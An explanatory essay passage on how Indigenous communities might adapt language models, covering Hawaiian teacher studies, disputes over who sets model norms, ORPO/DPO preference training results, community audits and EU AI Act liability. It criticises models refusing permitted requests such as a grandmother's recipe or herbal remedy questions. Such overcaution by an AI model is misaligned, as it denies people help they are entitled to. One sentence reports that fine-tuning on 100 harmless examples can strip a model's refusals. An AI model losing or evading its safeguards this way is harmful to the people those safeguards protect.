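A community may also want fewer refusals. The grandmother in the same example wants a recipe for the bird without the paragraph on protected wildlife. Traditional medicine raises a similar problem because SORRY-Bench, the test Hawkins and colleagues used, counts unqualified medical advice as harmful. A model that scores well on it might refuse to tell a healer's apprentice how long to boil a medicinal bark.

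In other cases, the community and the upstream developer both want the model to answer, but they would give different answers, for example on whether a son should leave his parents for a job in the city. These conflicts are harder to notice than an unwanted refusal, because a fluent answer gives no sign that anything is wrong.

### What teachers in Hawaiʻi objected to

Public schools in Hawaiʻi must include Hawaiian language and culture in their teaching, and 22 of them have immersion programmes taught mainly in Hawaiian. *I Would Never Trust Anything Western* (Mhasakar, Baker-Ramos and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15 educators from schools with these programmes, and interviewed four, about using chatbots to prepare computer science lessons that draw on Hawaiian culture.

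One teacher reported that ChatGPT portrayed colonisation in a "positive light", and feared that a whole generation would see its own culture that way. Another teacher got better results by asking for answers "from an Indigenous Hawaiian epistemology", meaning a Hawaiian way of knowing. She found it strange that she had to ask, since someone who wants a lesson in Hawaiian probably doesn't want a Western perspective. Mhasakar and colleagues recommend that tools for these schools use Hawaiian ways of knowing by default.

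Twelve of the 15 educators surveyed said they would use a tool built for Hawaiian immersion teaching, and the other three were unsure. The study's title, a quotation, suggests more hostility to AI than these results show. The educators objected mainly to the models' defaults and to not knowing where the information came from.

For *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), Zhao, Cha and colleagues held four one-hour workshops in March 2025 with 22 teachers from two public elementary schools on the island of Oʻahu. They showed the teachers real output from ChatGPT and Gemini, including a maths problem about picking pineapples, a simulated Captain Cook who described his visits to Hawaiʻi as feats of navigation, and a picture of a Hawaiian classroom. The teachers discussed what was wrong with the output, then sketched tools to help them catch such problems.

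Half the teachers had come across biased output in their own work. They described invented facts, shallow stereotypes, history told from the American government's side, and pictures that made Hawaiian culture look like a thing of the past. One had asked ChatGPT to organise a year's worth of traditional stories, and it mixed up two about Māui, one about finding the islands and one about capturing the sun.

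Almost all the complaints in both studies were about answers, not refusals. That fits the teachers' work, since lesson planning seldom triggers a refusal. People asking about hunting or medicine might have different complaints. The two studies shared three researchers, had small samples, and didn't test an adapted model. They are good evidence of what these teachers wanted but can't show what Hawaiians in general want.

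### Three claims to authority

One position is that a people's right to govern itself includes deciding how its model behaves. The Māori research programme Tikanga in Technology wants Māori rules to apply to a system's design and outputs, and Paula Starr of the Cherokee Nation would exclude any tool that compromises Cherokee values. The CARE principles' "authority to control" covers only data, but a similar argument applies to a model's behaviour. An assistant that talks to children in their own language does part of a teacher's job, and the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples recognises Indigenous peoples' right to control schools that teach in their languages. So a people that decides what its schools teach about a ceremony should also be able to decide what its chatbot tells children about it.

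The best reply is that the same Declaration requires anyone exercising these rights to respect everyone's human rights. A published model also differs from a school, which teaches only its own pupils, because anybody can download the model.

European Union lawmakers have acted on a different principle, that some protections belong to people outside the group that controls a model. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a guide to the EU's main law on AI, lists nine banned practices. The newest ban, which takes effect in December 2026, covers AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The person in such an image has no vote in the organisation that adapted the model, so the organisation can't waive her protection. The same reasoning applies to instructions for making weapons or defrauding strangers.

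Communities have reason to be wary of this argument, because outsiders have often treated practices they disliked as harms. In 2009 the EU banned most trade in seal products, largely because its citizens found the hunts cruel. It exempted products from traditional Inuit hunts, but Inuit organisations still challenged the ban in court. If a model declines to explain how to butcher a seal, the refusal may only spare some people discomfort without preventing any harm.

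A third position is that upstream rules are one company's values, so a community that changes them isn't removing a neutral safeguard. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *Culturally-Grounded Governance for Multilingual Language Models* that existing rules for AI largely assume English-centred data and a uniform population of users. Their paper reviews other research and doesn't test any company's rules, so it supports the general point better than it supports a complaint about a particular refusal. Outside values can enter a model at several stages; for example, a Chinese company's model wrote the safety answers for Olmo 3.

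A rule written by one company can still be right. Refusing to help someone poison a well, for example, protects people in Nunavut as well as in California. A tribal council's rules also reflect the values of one body, and some members of the tribe may have had no more say in them than in the company's rules.

### Does harm to outsiders draw the line?

One possible compromise between these positions is for the community to keep the refusals that protect outsiders and make its own decisions about its knowledge and way of life.

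This settles many cases. The model still refuses to explain how to make a bomb, and the community decides who may hear about the mourning ceremony. The model gives the grandmother her recipe if her people have the right to hunt the bird, because lecturing her then protects nobody. If the species is protected and they have no such right, the question belongs to wildlife law, which a chatbot is poorly suited to enforce.

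The compromise becomes harder to apply when the community's own knowledge could hurt a stranger. Suppose healers treat fevers with a root that looks like a poisonous one. An apprentice digs it up with her teacher beside her, but someone who downloads the model in another country has only the text. The community could include the full recipe in a version that runs on its own computers behind a login, and leave it out of the version it publishes. What a model should say therefore depends partly on who can use it.

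The compromise doesn't settle some cases. Suppose a sixteen-year-old tells the assistant, in the community's language, that her uncle beats her. The upstream model would give her a helpline number. Some elders want the assistant to send her to the senior members of her family, who have always dealt with such matters. One of them is the uncle's brother. No outsider is at risk, and the girl isn't asking for restricted knowledge. Treating this as the community's own affair could leave her safety to people she fears. But the helpline may not help her either, if nobody there speaks her language, or if she grew up hearing how welfare officers took her grandmother away as a child.

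A better rule would extend protection from serious harm to everybody, including members, and let the community decide how to provide it. The assistant could name a trusted aunt, a local nurse and the helpline, but it could not tell the girl to keep quiet. People could still disagree about what counts as serious harm. Parents who want to treat a child's cancer with herbs alone may believe that the hospital is the greater danger, and neither the upstream developer nor the community's leaders can resolve that disagreement by writing a rule.

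### Who speaks for the community?

The teachers in Zhao's study broadly agreed that the community should control any tool for checking AI output, but disagreed about what that meant. One workshop favoured oversight by state education officials, such as the Office of Hawaiian Education. Another wanted no government or political involvement, and a third was interested in leaving oversight to each school. All 22 were teachers at two schools on one island, so a whole people would probably be more divided.

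They also disagreed about what was offensive. Most objected to the pineapple problem, because pineapple plantations played a part in the colonisation of Hawaiʻi, but some saw no bias in it. Even people who speak Hawaiian may not share an outlook. One teacher described reading in a Hawaiian-language newspaper that surfing was bad.

No students or cultural practitioners took part in the workshops, so the study can't show how generations differ, but some likely disagreements are easy to imagine:

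- An elder may want the model to say nothing about a ceremony, while her grandson in a distant city has no other way to learn about it.
- A learner may want an assistant that accepts half-English sentences, which a fluent speaker may hear as the language falling apart.
- A young woman may want advice about telling her family she is gay, and her grandparents may not want the assistant to discuss it at all.

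Community members who live away from where decisions are made can easily lose their say. Most members of Te Hiku Media's iwi, for example, live outside the Far North, so a decision made at meetings there could leave out most of the people it affects.

Training can make the problem worse. Liu and colleagues found that models tend to exaggerate the majority view in their training examples, so a model might hardly ever mention the view of a minority that lost a vote.

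One way round this is for the model to attribute each view, for instance by noting that families on the coast tell a story one way and families inland another. Some teachers in Zhao's study sketched a similar tool, which would show who wrote a source, who taught that person, and who taught the teacher. When two people interpret the same proverb differently, these teachers would judge each interpretation by the line of teachers behind it. A librarian in the earlier study said that Western catalogues credit whoever wrote a story down, while Hawaiian stories often include where they came from and who passed them on.

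Naming the source of each view doesn't suit every dispute. Zhao and colleagues warn that presenting the erasure of Hawaiian history as one perspective among several could downplay the injustice. Naming sources also doesn't help with refusals, since an assistant can't both describe a ceremony and keep it private. When community members disagree about restricted knowledge, it makes sense to keep that knowledge closed while they debate, for the same reason Keegan has held back the Waikato-Maniapoto voice.

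### Training on members' preferences

Once a community has decided what it wants, it still has to change how the model behaves. One way is preference training, in which members choose the better of two answers to each question.

Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope*, used preference training to reduce insulting and stereotyped answers about 11 cultures. They compared two methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) measures the model's progress against a frozen copy of its earlier self. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) needs no copy. In simplified form, ORPO tries to minimise:

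loss = −log P(chosen) − λ log [R / (1 + R)]

R = odds(chosen) / odds(rejected), where odds = P / (1 − P)

P is the model's average probability per token for an answer, and λ sets the weight of the comparison. The first term trains the model to write the chosen answer, as supervised fine-tuning would. The second penalises the model if the rejected answer remains likely. If the chosen answer has a P of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.5, R is 0.67 and R / (1 + R) is 0.4. If training changes these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.2, R rises to 6 and the fraction to 0.86, so the penalty shrinks.

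The training data contained about 18,600 hostile questions, such as why a particular people exploits the poor, and 6,700 harmless ones. The researchers tested the models on 814 "global" questions, which ask the same thing about every culture, and 348 "local" ones, which draw on stereotypes about a particular culture. GPT-4 and a guard model judged the answers, and four experts settled disagreements. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers to single questions.

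| Model | Test | Before training | After DPO | After ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Local | 71.96 | 38.67 | 2.35 |
| Mistral 7B | Global | 17.69 | 14.74 | 3.07 |
| Llama 2 7B | Local | 34.99 | 14.11 | 2.17 |
| Llama 2 7B | Global | 36.12 | 11.55 | 1.23 |
| Phi 4B | Local | 35.64 | 56.40 | 2.42 |
| Phi 4B | Global | 9.34 | 32.56 | 3.07 |

Mistral's rate of harmful answers fell from 71.96 to 2.35 percent on local questions and from 17.69 to 3.07 percent on global ones. The paper's headline result, a fall from 71.96 to 3.07 percent, combines the starting rate on local questions with the final rate on global ones. Both improvements are still large, and Mistral's general knowledge score and its rate of refusing harmless requests hardly changed.

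The starting figures for the global test are doubtful, however. Banerjee and colleagues say they chose questions that most of their nine models had answered harmfully, yet in the published results those models gave harmful answers only 27 percent of the time on average.

The choice of method also mattered, since DPO made Phi worse on both tests. Banerjee and colleagues attribute ORPO's success to its odds-ratio penalty. ORPO also includes ordinary training on the chosen answers, which DPO doesn't, and this may have helped too.

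For a community, it matters more who chose the preferred answers. The paper's abstract mentions feedback from diverse annotators, but its method section describes models choosing between answers that other models wrote. In some pairs, a safe answer from a Llama model was preferred to an answer that the researchers had asked a Mistral model to make harmful. In others, GPT-4 chose between two safe answers. Student annotators checked whether test questions were harmful. Each of the 11 cultures represents the speakers of a major language, such as Arabic or Spanish, and none is Indigenous.

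The experiment therefore shows that preference training can stop a small model from insulting people. That is useful, but a model can avoid insulting a people without following any of its norms. A community could use the same training method with its own members as judges, paying particular attention to pairs in which both answers are polite but only one follows the community's norms. If Kwak'wala's hundred or so fluent speakers judged a set as large as Banerjee's, each would have about 190 pairs to judge. Members who aren't fluent could judge many of the pairs in English.

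### Written principles

A community can also write its values down. A developer can insert the text before every conversation, or have another model judge which of two answers fits the text better and use those judgments as preference data. Members who would never look at a training set can read, debate and amend a page of principles.

The Swiss Apertus project used a model from Alibaba to score answers against the project's charter. A community that copied this procedure would rely on a company's model to interpret the community's principles. Short principles leave a lot to interpret; "respect elders", for example, doesn't specify what a model should do when a user's grandfather is wrong about a vaccine.

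Principles would be more useful with worked cases attached, such as three questions about mourning and the answers members agreed on. The community could also use the cases to check the model that acts as judge. None of the Indigenous projects described here has published principles of this kind for a chat model.

### Audits by community members

In an audit, people use a system and examine its output for failures. Zhao and colleagues turned their teachers' sketches into a design for a browser extension that works with several chatbots. A teacher who doubts an answer could look up the source and its line of teachers, flag the answer and explain the problem. A more experienced member would review the report, which would go into a database the community keeps on its own machines. Beginners could start with simpler tasks and learn from earlier reports, and auditors who disagreed would record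 their reasons.

The workshops show why experience should count. Some teachers had never heard of the ʻohe kāpala, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth, so they couldn't tell that the AI-generated picture of one was wrong. A Native Hawaiian teacher in another workshop rejected the AI output and said new arrivals from the mainland would use it without questioning it. But if only experts can judge, the work falls on a few people who are probably busy already. Zhao and colleagues warn against putting that burden on members of a marginalised community.

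The extension is only a design, and nobody has tested whether it would catch errors. The researchers first planned a general auditing tool for Hawaiʻi's teachers, but dropped the idea after the workshops because it could misrepresent knowledge that belongs to particular places and families.

An audit could achieve more with an adapted model than with ChatGPT. A teacher who flags a bad answer from ChatGPT can warn colleagues, but only OpenAI can change the model. A community that holds an adapted model's weights can pair a flagged answer with a better one and train on both. The community can also decide that the model isn't good enough and stop using it, which Zhao and colleagues consider a legitimate result of an audit.

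### Who is legally answerable?

Under the EU's AI Act, an organisation that adapts a model and offers a chatbot under its own name is normally responsible for the chatbot, while the upstream developer is responsible for the original model. The Act applies to anyone who offers an adapted model in the EU, including Sámi organisations in Sweden and Finland.

The EU AI Act doesn't settle who is responsible for a fine-tuned model, as the law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). Under guidelines the European Commission issued to fill this gap, a modifier becomes the provider of a general-purpose model, with a provider's legal duties, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or potential for large-scale harm. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a change counts as significant if the modification uses more than a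 third of the computation used to train the original model.

Hardly any community will come near that threshold. When training updates every weight, computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. A third of Olmo 3's pretraining would be about two trillion tokens, roughly 2,700 times as much text as the BYOL team used for Māori. Many upstream developers don't disclose how much computation they used, and for their models the guidelines substitute fixed limits, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains.

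A community that did cross the threshold would have to document only its changes and the new training data. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

A company that stays below the threshold still has some responsibility. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, another law firm's guide, explains that if the company markets a modestly fine-tuned model under its own brand, it is the provider of an AI system. A system is the finished product, such as a tutoring app, and its provider's duties depend on what people use it for. The Commission lists exam scoring as an example of a high-risk use, so a language school that used its adapted model to mark final exams could face much heavier duties than one that used it for conversation practice.

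*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reports that lawmakers have postponed the rules for high-risk systems to late 2027 or 2028. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still writing guidance on how responsibility passes from one organisation to the next.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models by evaluating models, restricting access to them, and fining providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). These powers are aimed at companies like Meta and Google and pose little risk to a small language organisation that stays below the threshold.

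The threshold is a poor guide to safety, however, because it measures computation instead of behaviour. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge describes institutions whose fine-tuning quickly changed what an open-weight model could do, even with fairly small datasets. Guo and colleagues found that training Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmless examples can remove its refusals. Under the Commission's test, an organisation that did this by accident would not become the model's provider, so it would have no duty as a model provider to document the change, and the upstream developer's documents would still describe the original model.

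The guidelines also cover only the AI Act. A person harmed by a chatbot's medical advice would have to seek compensation under other laws, which vary between countries. A Māori or Kwakwaka'wakw organisation that serves only its own people in its home country would probably fall outside the Act, but it would still have to follow that country's law and the upstream developer's licence.
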